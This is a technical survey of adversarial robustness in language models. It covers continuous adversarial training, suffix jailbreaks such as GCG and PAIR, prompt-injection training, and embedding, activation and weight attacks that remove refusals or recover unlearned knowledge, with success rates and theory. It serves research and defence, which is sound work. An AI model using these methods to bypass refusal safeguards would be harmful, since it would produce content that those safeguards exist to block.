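The σ values are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The O notation hides constants. The training limit ε appears only in the denominator, so a larger ε lowers the bound on the attacker's damage if the embedding matrix stays the same. Training on small shifts in embedding space can thus protect against changes to the inputs, which is the effect Fu and Wang wanted to explain.

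Their formula for the trained model shows how this happens. Suppose the embedding matrix stretches all d directions equally, the inputs vary equally in every direction and the prompt has many examples. Training with perturbations then multiplies the model's ordinary prediction by

1 / (1 + (r × d)²)

where r is ε as a fraction of the typical embedding length. With r = 0.1, the factor is 1/2 in ten dimensions and about 1/100 in a hundred. A small ε can therefore have a large effect when there are many dimensions.

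But the same factor applies to both the correct part of the prediction and the part that the attacker controls, so as ε grows, the model's answers shrink towards zero whatever the prompt contains. An attack cannot change the error of a model that always answers zero, but such a model is useless. It is the regression counterpart of a chat model that refuses everything. The O(1) term in the bound allows this outcome.

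Fu and Wang also simplify the proof by assuming normally distributed data and a particular starting point for training, and by replacing the training loss with a larger one that is easier to solve. This replacement probably exaggerates the shrinkage. Their theorem requires the embedding space to have no more dimensions than the input, which is reasonable for language models if we count one input dimension per vocabulary token.

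The embedding matrix is learned during training, so a different ε may produce different singular values. The bound alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the error falls.

The theorem also assumes a limit on the test attacker. The bound grows with ρ, and it guarantees nothing if ρ is unlimited. Fu and Wang cite an earlier result that an attacker who can change even one example without limit can make a transformer of this kind predict anything.

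### ER-CAT

The fraction in the bound grows if some singular values are very large, which raises the numerator, or if one is very small, which lowers the denominator. To improve CAT, Fu and Wang's method, ER-CAT (embedding-regularized continuous adversarial training), adds a penalty for singular values that differ from their average. For example, singular values of 3, 2 and 1 have a penalty of 1² + 0² + 1² = 2, while three values of 2 have none. If ε is negligible, the fraction is 98 in the first case and 3 in the second.

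The table gives results for two of the six attacks and the win rate against Davinci003. Each cell shows results for the original model, then CAT, then ER-CAT. Fu and Wang ran each attack prompt five times on 100 harmful requests and averaged the success rates.

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4% | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0% | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1% |
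| Mistral 7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6% | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2% | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1% |
| Llama-2 7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6% | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6% | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4% | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8% | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8% | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6% | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0% | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6% | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4% |

Across the 36 combinations of model and attack, ER-CAT did better than CAT in 18, worse in 13 and the same in 5. Fu and Wang argue that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off between utility and robustness, because Vicuna and Mistral kept more utility at similar robustness, while Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 became more robust at similar utility. Llama-3.1 fits neither description, since its win rate fell by a further 16 points and BEAST, another attack that searches over suffix tokens, succeeded 9.0% of the time instead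 of 4.4%.

Even the improvements are hard to attribute to the penalty, because the ER-CAT runs gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.1, while the CAT runs gave it 0.5. A lower weight alone would tend to preserve utility and reduce robustness, and Vicuna showed both changes. Fu and Wang were surprised to find that varying the strength of the penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 made little consistent difference. They suspect that the training algorithm cancels much of the change by rescaling the gradients.

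These experiments also don't test the theorem's main prediction, because ε was 0.05 in every run. The best evidence that a larger ε gives more robustness still comes from the seven Gemma models from Xhonneux and colleagues, whose utility fell as their robustness rose.

### Short suffixes and long suffixes

A trainer can limit how many tokens the attacker adds instead of how far an embedding moves. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that training against short suffixes protects against much longer ones. They say that training on suffixes of length proportional to √M is enough to resist a suffix of M tokens.

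Their theory uses the same kind of linear transformer, without the embedding matrix. The part of the error bound that depends on suffix length is proportional to

M_test² / M_train⁴

Here M_train and M_test are the numbers of altered examples in training and testing. Doubling the training length therefore offsets a suffix four times as long. For example, training on 10 examples and testing on 100 gives the same value, 1, as training on 5 and testing on 25.

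The theory still has a norm limit for each altered example, of the order of √d for inputs with d dimensions. Fu and colleagues justify it by treating each suffix token as a replacement for a blank padding token. If we represent a token as a list with a 1 in its own place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, every swap has a length of √2. The limit is therefore meant to be large enough to include any token. It fits a text attack much better than the 0.05 to 0.1 used in CAT, though the theory also assumes that the suffix is not too long compared with the rest of the prompt.

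They then trained five language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and tested them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. In all their experiments, training on 20-token suffixes reduced the attack success rate by at least 30%, even at the longest test length. That training took about 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50 tokens.

When the test attack was also GCG, the success rate rose with √M_test / M_train on every model, with correlations above 0.7. The relationship was inconsistent for attacks the models had not trained on. On Llama-3, for example, the correlation was 0.26 for BEAST and 0.0 for GCQ. Two other attacks showed no clear relationship on most models, which Fu and colleagues attribute to training having cut their success rates almost to zero. Where BEAST and GCQ showed no relationship, they could report only that the success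 rate was at most 50%, which is a weak defence.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed WARDEN, cite Fu and colleagues' work as support for continuous adversarial training. The support is indirect, because Fu and colleagues trained their language models only on text. Their experiments do show that a model can resist attacks stronger than those it was trained on, if the attacks are of the same kind.

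### Where the protection did not carry over

Transfer has been least reliable against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, and longer training suffixes helped little. Fu and colleagues found that PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 84% to 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, but was 55% after training on 50-token suffixes. On Qwen2.5 it was 20% after training on 5-token suffixes and 26% after training on 50-token suffixes. The success rate of DeepInception, which hides the request inside a fictional scene, fell to 0% on both models, so not all attacks that avoid suffixes share PAIR's resistance to this training.

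CAT had a similar problem with PAIR on Phi-3-mini and Mistral. One likely reason is that the models had partly learned to refuse a style of sentence, the blunt command. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed while chatting with the models that they accepted harmful requests phrased as polite questions. Small perturbations around blunt commands don't correct this, because a polite version has different words and a different length. The inpainting prompts of Hu and colleagues probably exploit the same weakness.

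Prompt injection is a harder test of the idea. An attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page that an AI agent will read, and the agent should ignore them and carry on with the user's task. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried continuous training as a way to defend Llama-3.1-8B with little compute. They inserted ten vectors into each injected instruction, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "of", and optimized these vectors for five or ten steps to make the model obey the instruction. They then trained the model to prefer the answer to the user's real request.

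For comparison, they trained a model with the same loss on simple, fixed injections in text. They tested both kinds of model with six fixed injection templates and counted an attack as successful if any of the six worked. Attacks succeeded on 98.1% of examples against the undefended model, 1.8% against the text-trained model, and between 2.2% and 7.0% against the six continuous versions.

Some of those versions also lost a lot of ability. The version with vectors placed between sentences and ten search steps had one of the two lowest attack success rates, 2.2%, but it scored 25.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 46.7% for the text-trained model. Its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 84.4% to 69.7%. More search steps lowered the attack success rate at every placement but also lowered scores on most utility tests.

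This result is weaker evidence against continuous training than it looks. The vectors were added to the prompt, so the experiment did not copy CAT's small shifts to existing tokens. The search was also short. At Chen and colleagues' learning rate, each step changes each number in a vector by roughly 0.0005, so ten steps could move a 4,096-number vector by only about 0.3. The baseline of 1.8% also left little room for improvement. There was much more room against attacks that adapt to the model, three of which succeeded 85% to 95% of the time against the text-trained model, but Chen and colleagues report no results for the continuous versions against such attacks.

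Training on stronger text attacks helped there. Chen and colleagues used PAIR to search for the best injection in 240 attempts per training example. With the loss unchanged, the three adaptive attacks then succeeded 24% to 32% of the time. This training takes a lot of compute. Their full method, which also changes the loss, took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter model.

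## What an attacker who holds the weights can change

An attacker who holds the weights can give the model vectors that don't match the embedding of any real token. How much this helps the attacker depends on which of the model's numbers they change. Placing a few extra vectors in the prompt is the best-studied case and one of the mildest.

### The allowed changes side by side

Let x be a prompt and E(x) its embeddings, one vector of d numbers per token. The model's weights are θ, and h(l, i) is the activation that layer l computes for token i. Each attack changes one of these.

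| Attack | What the model runs on | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Text suffix | E(x) followed by E(s), where s is any k tokens | Real tokens only |
| Bounded change to existing embeddings | E(x) + δ, with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε for every token i | ε |
| Appended free vectors | E(x) followed by v₁, …, v_k, where each v_j is any vector of d numbers | None |
| Activation edit | h(l, i) + δ(l, i) in place of h(l, i), for any layers and tokens | None |
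| Weight change | θ + Δ in place of θ, for any Δ | None |

The first row is a finite set, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000^k possible suffixes of k tokens. The second row is the set that CAT trains on, in the form that Fu and Wang use.

The rows overlap. An attacker who can append free vectors can reproduce any text suffix by setting each v_j to a token's embedding. Activation edits include changes to the embeddings if we count the embedding table as layer 0. Some activation edits are equivalent to weight changes, since adding the same vector to every token at one layer has the same effect as adding a constant term to that layer.

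Work on adapting models to new tasks has its own names for the methods in the last three rows. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) distinguishes soft prompting, which optimizes vectors placed before the input, from prefix tuning, which adds trained vectors inside every attention layer, and from tuning the weights. Soft prompting belongs in the third row, though its vectors usually come before the text instead of after it. Prefix tuning is closest to the fourth row.

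The number of values the attacker controls grows quickly down the table. In a model with 4,096 numbers per vector and 32 layers, ten appended vectors contain 40,960 numbers. An attacker who edits a single token's activation at every layer can change 131,072 numbers, and one who edits the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model can change 8 billion.

More control does not always get the attacker more out of the model. An attacker could overwrite the last layer's vector at every step and so pick each next word, but they would then be writing the text themselves. A useful attack changes enough to stop the refusal and leaves the model to supply the content.

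### An appended vector has no original

A norm limit caps how far a vector moves from its original value, so it does not apply to appended vectors, which have no original. Appending vectors leaves the embeddings of the request unchanged, so a tester who measured the attack as CAT does would record a perturbation of zero.

A tester could instead cap the length of the appended vector itself. If the cap equals the average length of a token embedding, the attacker can still point the vector in any direction, which gives far more choice than the vocabulary does. Another option is to require each appended vector to be within ε of some real token's embedding. If ε is a tenth of the average embedding length, this is nearly a text attack, because token embeddings are usually more than one average length apart. These two caps allow very different attacks, so a robustness result for "embedding attacks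 at ε = 0.1" means little unless the tester explains which vectors the limit applies to and what they are measured against.

In their 2024 experiments, Schwinn and colleagues appended one to twenty vectors and set no limit on their size. They optimized the vectors with signed gradient steps, much as CAT's training search does, but updated all of them at once and did not shrink them back into a ball. They did not change the request's embeddings because doing so risked degrading the model's output.

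The attack targeted four models from 2023, namely Llama-2 7B, Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B and LlamaGuard 7B. When separate vectors were fitted to each harmful request, the attack eventually succeeded on every request for three of the models and on at least 99.4% for Vicuna. Getting a compliant opening took nine optimization steps on average.

These rates count a request as broken if any response during the optimization succeeded. In one set-up, the rate was 68.5% when only the first response with a compliant opening counted, and 100% when all of them did. The test for success was also crude. It only looked for the absence of refusal phrases, so nonsense would pass. Schwinn and colleagues therefore ran a toxicity classifier on the responses, and its scores rose significantly for all the models except Vicuna. The attacked responses were also more predictable to the models than their ordinary ones,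 which suggests that the text was not garbled. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct.

A single set of vectors could also work on requests it had not been fitted to. For Llama-2, Schwinn and colleagues fitted one set to 130 requests and tested it on the remaining three-quarters of the collection, where it succeeded 93.6% of the time after 90 steps. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model's weights to remove its refusals, which reached 88.8% after 50 steps and needed more memory. These results show that an attacker doesn't need to change the weights, although a comparison with only one fine-tuning recipe doesn't show that appended vectors beat weight changes in general.

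The same attack recovered information that a model had supposedly forgotten. The standard Llama-2 correctly answered 34.5% of 55 questions about Harry Potter, and a version trained to forget the books answered 3.6%. With appended vectors, the altered version gave the right answer to up to 30.9% of the questions in at least one of its attempts. That figure isn't quite comparable with the 34.5%, because the standard model had only one attempt at each question. Sampling 100 answers from the altered version without any attack produced the right answer to 27.8% of the questions.

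Adding more vectors often made the attack less effective. In the Harry Potter test, one appended vector worked better than twenty in every configuration. On Vicuna, the success rate of a shared set of vectors fell from 87.1% to 71.2% as the number of vectors rose. Schwinn and colleagues think the attack overfits, producing the compliant opening at the expense of what follows. Large edits can damage a model's output as well as weaken its refusals, so an attacker with no limit on the size of edits may still choose smaller ones.

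They also left open whether the size of the perturbation an attack needs is a useful measure of a model's robustness. It might be, and the models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained with CAT and CAPO resisted small embedding changes better than the originals. But someone with the weights can use a longer vector just as easily as a short one, so the size needed would matter to them only if vectors that large spoiled the answer.

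### How many tokens one vector can control

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much output an attacker can dictate by changing a few vectors. The attacker adds a perturbation of any size to the embeddings of the first a tokens of a text. They want the model to continue with an exact sequence of t tokens, always taking its most likely next token. Fort defined t_max as the longest sequence that the attack achieves half the time, and found that it grows in proportion to a:

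t_max = κ × a

The constant κ (kappa) is the number of output tokens that one attacked token controls.

His explanation comes from counting bits. An embedding has d numbers, each stored with p bits, so a attacked tokens give the attacker a × d × p bits to set. Picking one token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂ V bits, so an output of t tokens takes t × log₂ V. Suppose the attacker must spend χ (chi) bits of input for each bit of output. Then

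a × d × p = χ × t_max × log₂ V, which gives κ = dp / (χ log₂ V)

Pythia-1.4B, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI, has d = 2,048 and p = 16, so one vector contains 32,768 bits. Its vocabulary of 50,304 tokens needs 15.6 bits per token, so the measured κ of 128.4 tokens amounts to about 2,005 bits. Dividing 32,768 by 2,005 gives χ ≈ 16.3, which matches the paper.

This check only confirms the arithmetic, because χ is calculated from κ. The theory's two testable predictions are that the controllable output grows linearly with the number of attacked tokens and that χ is about the same for different models. The first held up well. The linear fit also held when Fort let the attacker change only a fraction of each vector's numbers, or required one perturbation to work for several texts at once. For instance, an attacker who controls an eighth of one vector in Pythia-1.4B should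 be able to dictate about 16 tokens.

The second prediction is much rougher.

| Model | Numbers per vector (d) | Tokens controlled per vector (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
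| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

Fort calls χ remarkably constant, and it stays between 15 and 25 across the Pythia models, which differ fortyfold in size. But Pythia-2.8B has a lower κ than Pythia-1.4B, even though its vectors have more dimensions. If its χ were 16.3, its κ would be about 161 instead of 105. Phi-1, the clearest outlier, has the same size and vector dimension as Phi-1.5, but one of its vectors controls only about half as many tokens. Something besides the dimension clearly matters, perhaps the training data.

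If the formula held for a model like Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 numbers per vector and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and χ were between 15 and 49, one vector could determine roughly 80 to 260 tokens. This estimate extrapolates from small 2023 models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, none of which had been trained to refuse requests. Fort expects that adversarial training would change χ, so it would be interesting to measure on models trained with CAT or LAT.

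The texts and targets were random tokens, which makes the test demanding in one way, because random tokens are about the least likely thing for a model to write. Fort saw little difference in early trials with natural text. But dictating a known sequence gives the attacker no new information, since they must already have the 128 tokens. Carlini and colleagues found that chat models of 2023 continued a harmful reply once it had begun, so a few dictated tokens could be enough for a jailbreak. One vector could dictate far more than that in most of the models Fort tested.

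Putting ordinary tokens between the attacked vector and the output did little to protect Pythia-70M. Attacks worked equally well with up to 100 such tokens. With 2,000, which nearly fills the model's context window, one vector still controlled about 8 output tokens. Fort ran the detailed experiments on embeddings and reports that attacks on later layers worked equally well in exploratory tests.

The formula has no term for the size of the perturbation, so we can't use it to calculate how κ would shrink under a given ε. Fort leaves size-limited attacks to later work.

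### Why text gives less control

The same counting explains why a token gives an attacker much less control than a free vector. In Pythia-70M, choosing a token gives the attacker 15.6 bits and choosing a vector gives them 8,192, about 525 times as many. When Fort searched for token replacements that would force a given output, he needed about 8 input tokens for each output token. A free vector controlled 24 output tokens, about 200 times as many as one input token did. Tokens were therefore about 2.6 times as effective, relative to vectors, as the bit counts predicted. Fort's search fixed one token at a time, so a better search might have narrowed the gap between tokens and vectors further.

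Tokens are also harder to search, because there are no points between them. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether some text prompt of limited length brings a model's loss below a given value, even for a single question and answer. No known method solves every NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But this result concerns the worst case. The proof builds a transformer for which finding the prompt would solve a given logic puzzle. Attacks such as GCG regularly find working prompts for real models, because they don't need the best prompt and real models are not built to encode such puzzles.

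Yu and colleagues also prove that text prompts are incomplete. For some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can be made to give every possible set of answers by changing a text prompt of limited length. We should expect this because a task with enough questions has more possible sets of answers than there are prompts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000¹⁰ prompts of ten tokens but 32,000¹¹ possible sets of one-token answers to eleven questions, so most of these sets cannot be produced by any ten-token prompt. Yu and colleagues contrast this limit with earlier proofs that free vectors can make a transformer memorize any finite dataset.

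### One unrestricted example

The result that one example changed without limit can dictate a prediction, which Fu and Wang cite, comes from Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*. Their model is the same kind of linear transformer, without the embedding matrix. Given M solved examples (x_i, y_i) and a new input x_q, the trained model predicts, apart from constants,

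ŷ = (1/M) × [ y₁(x₁ · x_q) + … + y_M(x_M · x_q) ]

where x_i · x_q multiplies the matching numbers of the two inputs and adds up the results. The attacker replaces one example and wants a particular prediction. The other examples contribute a fixed amount, so they only have to solve for the missing term.

Suppose there are four examples, the three untouched ones contribute 2 in total, and the attacker wants the model to predict 10. The sum in brackets must be 40, so the attacker's term must be 38. If their x has a product of 0.5 with x_q, they set y to 76. Some y works unless that product is exactly zero, which has probability zero for random inputs. Anwar and colleagues prove that the attacker can instead leave y unchanged, if it isn't zero, and choose x.

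The attack depends on y having no limit. If the attacker could only use values of y between −5 and 5, their term would lie between −2.5 and 2.5, and the prediction would stay between about −0.1 and 1.1. The averaging is vulnerable because it does not detect and exclude outliers. Ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data, has a similar problem.

Anwar and colleagues prove this only for the one-layer linear model. They also trained larger transformers, built like GPT-2, on the same task and used gradients to find attacks on them. Adversarial training made these models considerably more robust, even against an attacker who changed more examples than the attacks used in training.

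### What some transformer can do

Many theorems about ordinary transformers show only that a suitable transformer exists. The first of these, in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019), is that for any continuous function from one sequence of vectors to another, on a bounded set of inputs, some transformer approximates it as closely as we like. Each function may need a different transformer, with its own weights.

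Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) prove a stronger version in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*. A single transformer with unchanged weights can approximate every function whose output changes no faster than a fixed rate, given a suitable prompt of free vectors for each function.

The proof builds the transformer as a kind of lookup table. It rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, then assigns a prompt to each function and chooses the weights so that the prompt selects the right one. The weights must contain the answers for every function. On a grid with ten points, there are 10¹⁰ possible functions that take one number and return one number. With two numbers in and two out, the grid has 100 points and there are 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, possible functions.

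Later constructions are no closer to real models. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, calculated how long a prompt one of them, by Jerry Yao-Chieh Hu and colleagues, would need to memorize two pairs of short sequences. With vectors the size of those in BERT, a language model from 2018, the prompt would have to contain more than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ numbers, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe. For prefix tuning, one attention head per layer is enough in theory, with a depth that grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025), in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures*, point out that the proof includes no optimization or experiments, so it doesn't follow that anyone could find the right prefix in practice.

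These universality theorems have the form "there is a model g such that, for every function f, some prompt P makes g(P, x) close to f(x)". An attacker with a released model has to find a P that makes g(P, x) a harmful answer for that fixed g and a given request x. The proofs use a g whose weights are chosen only to respond to prompts, whereas a released model's weights were trained to predict text and hold conversations. A universality theorem therefore doesn't establish that a particular released model is open to attack. The attacker also needs much less than the theorems provide, since they want one kind of answer and not every function.

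Hsu and Lai's result comes closer to covering models that were not designed for the purpose. They prove that, with probability one, a transformer with one attention layer and random, untrained weights can approximate any function from a broad class if the prompt can contain arbitrary vectors. These functions take a point on a bounded surface, return one number and do not change too abruptly.

The construction uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. An old statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, predicts the value at x by averaging known values y_i at points x_i and giving nearby points more weight:

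estimate at x = Σ y_i exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2h²) / Σ exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2h²)

Here h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Hsu and Lai use one prompt vector for each known point, chosen so that attention gives it the right weight and reads the right value from it. Each vector must satisfy d_in + 2 linear equations, where d_in is the number of inputs to the function. It has more than d_in + 2 adjustable entries, so the equations have a solution unless the weights are degenerate, which random weights almost surely aren't.

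The solution may be a very long vector. A smaller h gives a sharper estimate, but the bound on vector length grows with 1/h², so halving h can quadruple it. For a smooth enough function on a two-dimensional surface, the bound grows with the square root of the number of prompt vectors. Using 100 times as many vectors to improve accuracy could therefore require each one to be ten times as long. Wider models can use shorter vectors. A norm limit would cap the accuracy of this construction, though other constructions might work with shorter vectors.

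Even this theorem doesn't apply directly to a released language model, which has dozens of layers with trained weights and produces text. These proofs also all omit the normalization step in which most real models rescale a vector before a layer processes it. That step would probably weaken any method that relies on making vectors very long.

### What no prompt can do

Proofs also show limits on what free vectors can do, and some hold for any transformer of a given kind. Wang and colleagues show that for a one-layer transformer, under mild conditions, there is a dataset of two examples that no prompt of any length can make it reproduce. The two inputs end in the same token. Attention builds the output for that token from the rest of the input and from the prompt. The prompt's contribution can differ in strength between the two inputs, but it points in the same direction for both. If the two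 correct answers require contributions in different directions, adding more prompt vectors doesn't help.

Changing the weights can reduce error further than prompt tuning can. When Wang and colleagues trained on datasets they had built to test this, the error from prompt tuning stopped falling after a certain prompt length, but a small change to the weights brought it below 10⁻¹⁰.

For deeper models, their limit depends on the size of the prompt. If the weights and prompt vectors are small enough, each layer changes its input so little that the whole network is one-to-one, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. No prompt of that size can then make the model answer two different inputs in exactly the same way. Larger prompt vectors can violate this condition. In their experiments with LLaMA 7B on ordinary language tasks, the norm of the prompt kept rising during tuning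 until the loss levelled off. Larger vectors seem to give a prompt more power, so a norm limit could restrict an attacker.

Meyer and colleagues prove a limit for any fixed transformer, whatever its depth. They show that the number of input–output pairs a prompt can make a model memorize grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. The proof covers the space of possible prompts with small balls. Prompts within one ball lead to nearly the same output, so the number of balls caps the number of outputs that the attacker can tell apart. Let r be the largest length of a vector, ε here the error we tolerate in the output, and L the most that the transformer can magnify a change to its input. A prompt of m_p vectors can reach only a tiny share of the possible outputs once the pairs together contain more than

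m_p × log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε)

output vectors. Suppose r is 30 times ε, and the model has 32 layers that can each magnify a change tenfold, so that L is 10³². The threshold is then about 34 output vectors for every prompt vector. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the limit is loose even for a model that magnifies changes enormously.

The proof also assumes that r is finite, because attention becomes more sensitive as its inputs grow, and L has no upper bound unless their size is capped. This assumption makes little difference on a real computer, which can't store arbitrarily large numbers.

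These limits apply to making a model reproduce many arbitrary answers with one prompt. An attacker who wants a harmful answer to one request has a much easier task, because the model can usually produce the answer already and the appended vectors only have to get past its refusal training.

Giving a model an ability it never had is harder. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) tested this by pretraining a network to predict the flips of coins with any bias, then trying to adapt it to a world with only two kinds of coin. A trained prefix of free vectors improved the predictions but never made them optimal. Tuning the weights gave more flexibility because it can change how the network updates its estimate after each flip, while a prefix can only change what the network starts from. Someone who wants a released model to learn something new would therefore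 do better to change its weights.

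## How large an activation edit can be before the model stops working

An attacker with the weights still needs a usable answer, so the main limit on the size of an activation edit is the damage it does to that answer. How much room this leaves the attacker depends on how fast refusal and usefulness each decline as the edit grows.

### A wider margin is still finite

In the simplest picture of refusal, the model computes a score from a single activation h and refuses if the score is above zero:

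score = w · h + b

Here w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. Adding an edit δ to h changes the score by w · δ. An edit of size ε lowers the score the most, by ε × ‖w‖, when it points directly against w. For example, if w is (3, 4), its length ‖w‖ is 5. If a harmful request has a score of 10, the model still refuses it after any edit of size 1, which can lower the score only to 5. An edit of size 2 can lower the score to zero, and a slightly larger one can end the refusal.

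The margin is the size of the smallest edit that brings the score to zero. It equals the score divided by the length of w, which is 2 in this example. Adversarial training can widen the margin by moving harmful requests farther from the boundary. Doubling w and b would not widen it, because the score and the length of w would both double. But if training produces a margin of 20, an attacker with no limit can use an edit of 21. An edit can lower any linear score unless w is zero, and a model with w equal to zero refuses either every prompt or none.

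This may be why the models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained resisted embedding attacks inside the epsilon-ball but not unlimited ones. Real refusals, however, don't depend on one linear score. A nonlinear model could in principle refuse whenever an activation looks abnormal. A long edit would then trigger a refusal, so the attacker would have to keep the activation within its normal range. Even if a long edit prevents a refusal, the model may stop working, because everything else it computes depends on the same vector.

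### What normalization does to a long edit

The normalization step before each layer rescales an activation to a standard length and multiplies each number by a learned factor. The layer therefore responds mainly to the activation's direction, and an edit's effect depends mostly on how much it changes that direction.

If an activation has length 100 and the edit is at right angles to it, the tangent of the angle between the original and edited activations is the edit's size divided by 100.

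| Edit size | Angle turned | Original part, after rescaling the whole vector to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6° | 0.995 |
| 100 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 84° | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 89° | 0.01 |

Increasing the edit's length from 10 to 100 turns the activation by another 39 degrees. Increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 5 degrees but cuts the remaining original content to a tenth. An attacker who keeps lengthening the edit soon gets almost no extra steering, while the model gradually loses information about its input.

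Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that a transformer's next-word probabilities stop depending on the prompt as an activation edit grows without limit. The edit adds a fixed vector, multiplied by a strength, to the activations of every token in the prompt. As the strength grows, the probabilities approach those that the vector alone would produce. When they steered towards joy at a strength of 200, "happiness" and "laughter" were among the most likely next words. The proof requires an edit at every token. An attacker who edits only one token's activation leaves the others intact, so the model can still use them to process the request.

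The same work describes what happens to small edits. In a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, the loss on ordinary text rises with the square of the strength at first:

increase in loss ≈ ½ × V × strength²

V measures how unevenly the vector raises and lowers the probabilities of different tokens. The loss has no term proportional to the strength because the model's predictions were already the best possible, so the loss curve is flat at zero strength and rises in both directions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested this on eleven models using a million tokens of web text. The loss was U-shaped near zero strength on all of them, and it levelled off at large strengths.

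They also proved, for the simplified model, that the probability of most words rises and then falls as the strength increases. Words unrelated to the target concept peak at lower strengths than words related to it. This suggests a middle range of strengths in which the model favours the concept but still has a reasonable choice of words. In their tests, the share of responses that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In the exceptions, punctuation marks sometimes became the most likely next tokens and the output degenerated.

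Length still has some effect. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Simple classifiers could detect these concepts about as well from activations rescaled to length 1 as from the originals, but did little better than chance when given only the lengths. So the activations' direction encoded most of the information about the concepts. But length affected perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. When Aparin and Gaintseva rotated every activation until its cosine with the concept's direction was 0.7, making the result 20% longer than the original cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the steering effect by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

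One suggested reason is that a longer vector has more room for the rest of the content. Another possible reason is that each layer normalizes only the copy of the activation it reads and adds its output to the original, so later layers change the direction of a longer activation less.

Adding a vector until the activation reached the target cosine with the concept also did less harm than rotating the activation to the same cosine at constant length. For an activation of length 100 that starts at right angles to the concept, the addition has size 98, while the rotation moves the activation by 76. The smaller edit did more damage, so we can't judge the harm to a model by the norm of the edit, even when two edits point the activation in the same direction.

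### Two curves for behaviour and utility

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, prove one theorem about how fast steering changes behaviour and another about how fast it reduces utility. They score behaviour as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one. For harmful requests, a model that always refuses scores +1 and one that always complies scores −1. Utility is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. The edit adds a vector of length r at each of several layers.

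The first theorem concerns edits that improve behaviour:

score(r) ≥ tanh(c × r + arctanh(score(0)))

Tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and +1, and arctanh is its inverse. The margin coefficient c combines how far the edit moves the final activation with how well that movement separates aligned from misaligned answers. The theorem assumes that the final activation moves in proportion to r. It also assumes that the movement favours every aligned answer over every misaligned one by at least a fixed amount, though a weaker version allows some exceptions.

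An attacker reverses the edit, and the bound then becomes an upper limit:

score(r) ≤ tanh(arctanh(score(0)) − c × r)

A score of 0.9 means that the model refuses 95% of the time, or odds of 19 to 1. If c is 1, each unit of edit size divides those odds by at least e², or about 7.4. The odds are at most 2.6 to 1 after one unit, and after two units the model complies more often than it refuses.

The second theorem limits utility:

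utility(r) ≤ P / (P + (1 − P) × a × (1 + k²r²/2))

P is the utility before the edit, a is a number between 0 and 1 (smaller values make the bound looser), and k is the product λσβ in Wolf and colleagues' notation, which measures how much noise the edit adds to the candidate answers. The theorem assumes that the edit has nothing to do with the question and therefore pushes those answers up or down at random. When T candidate answers make up most of the probability, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2/T, which is 80% for ten candidates.

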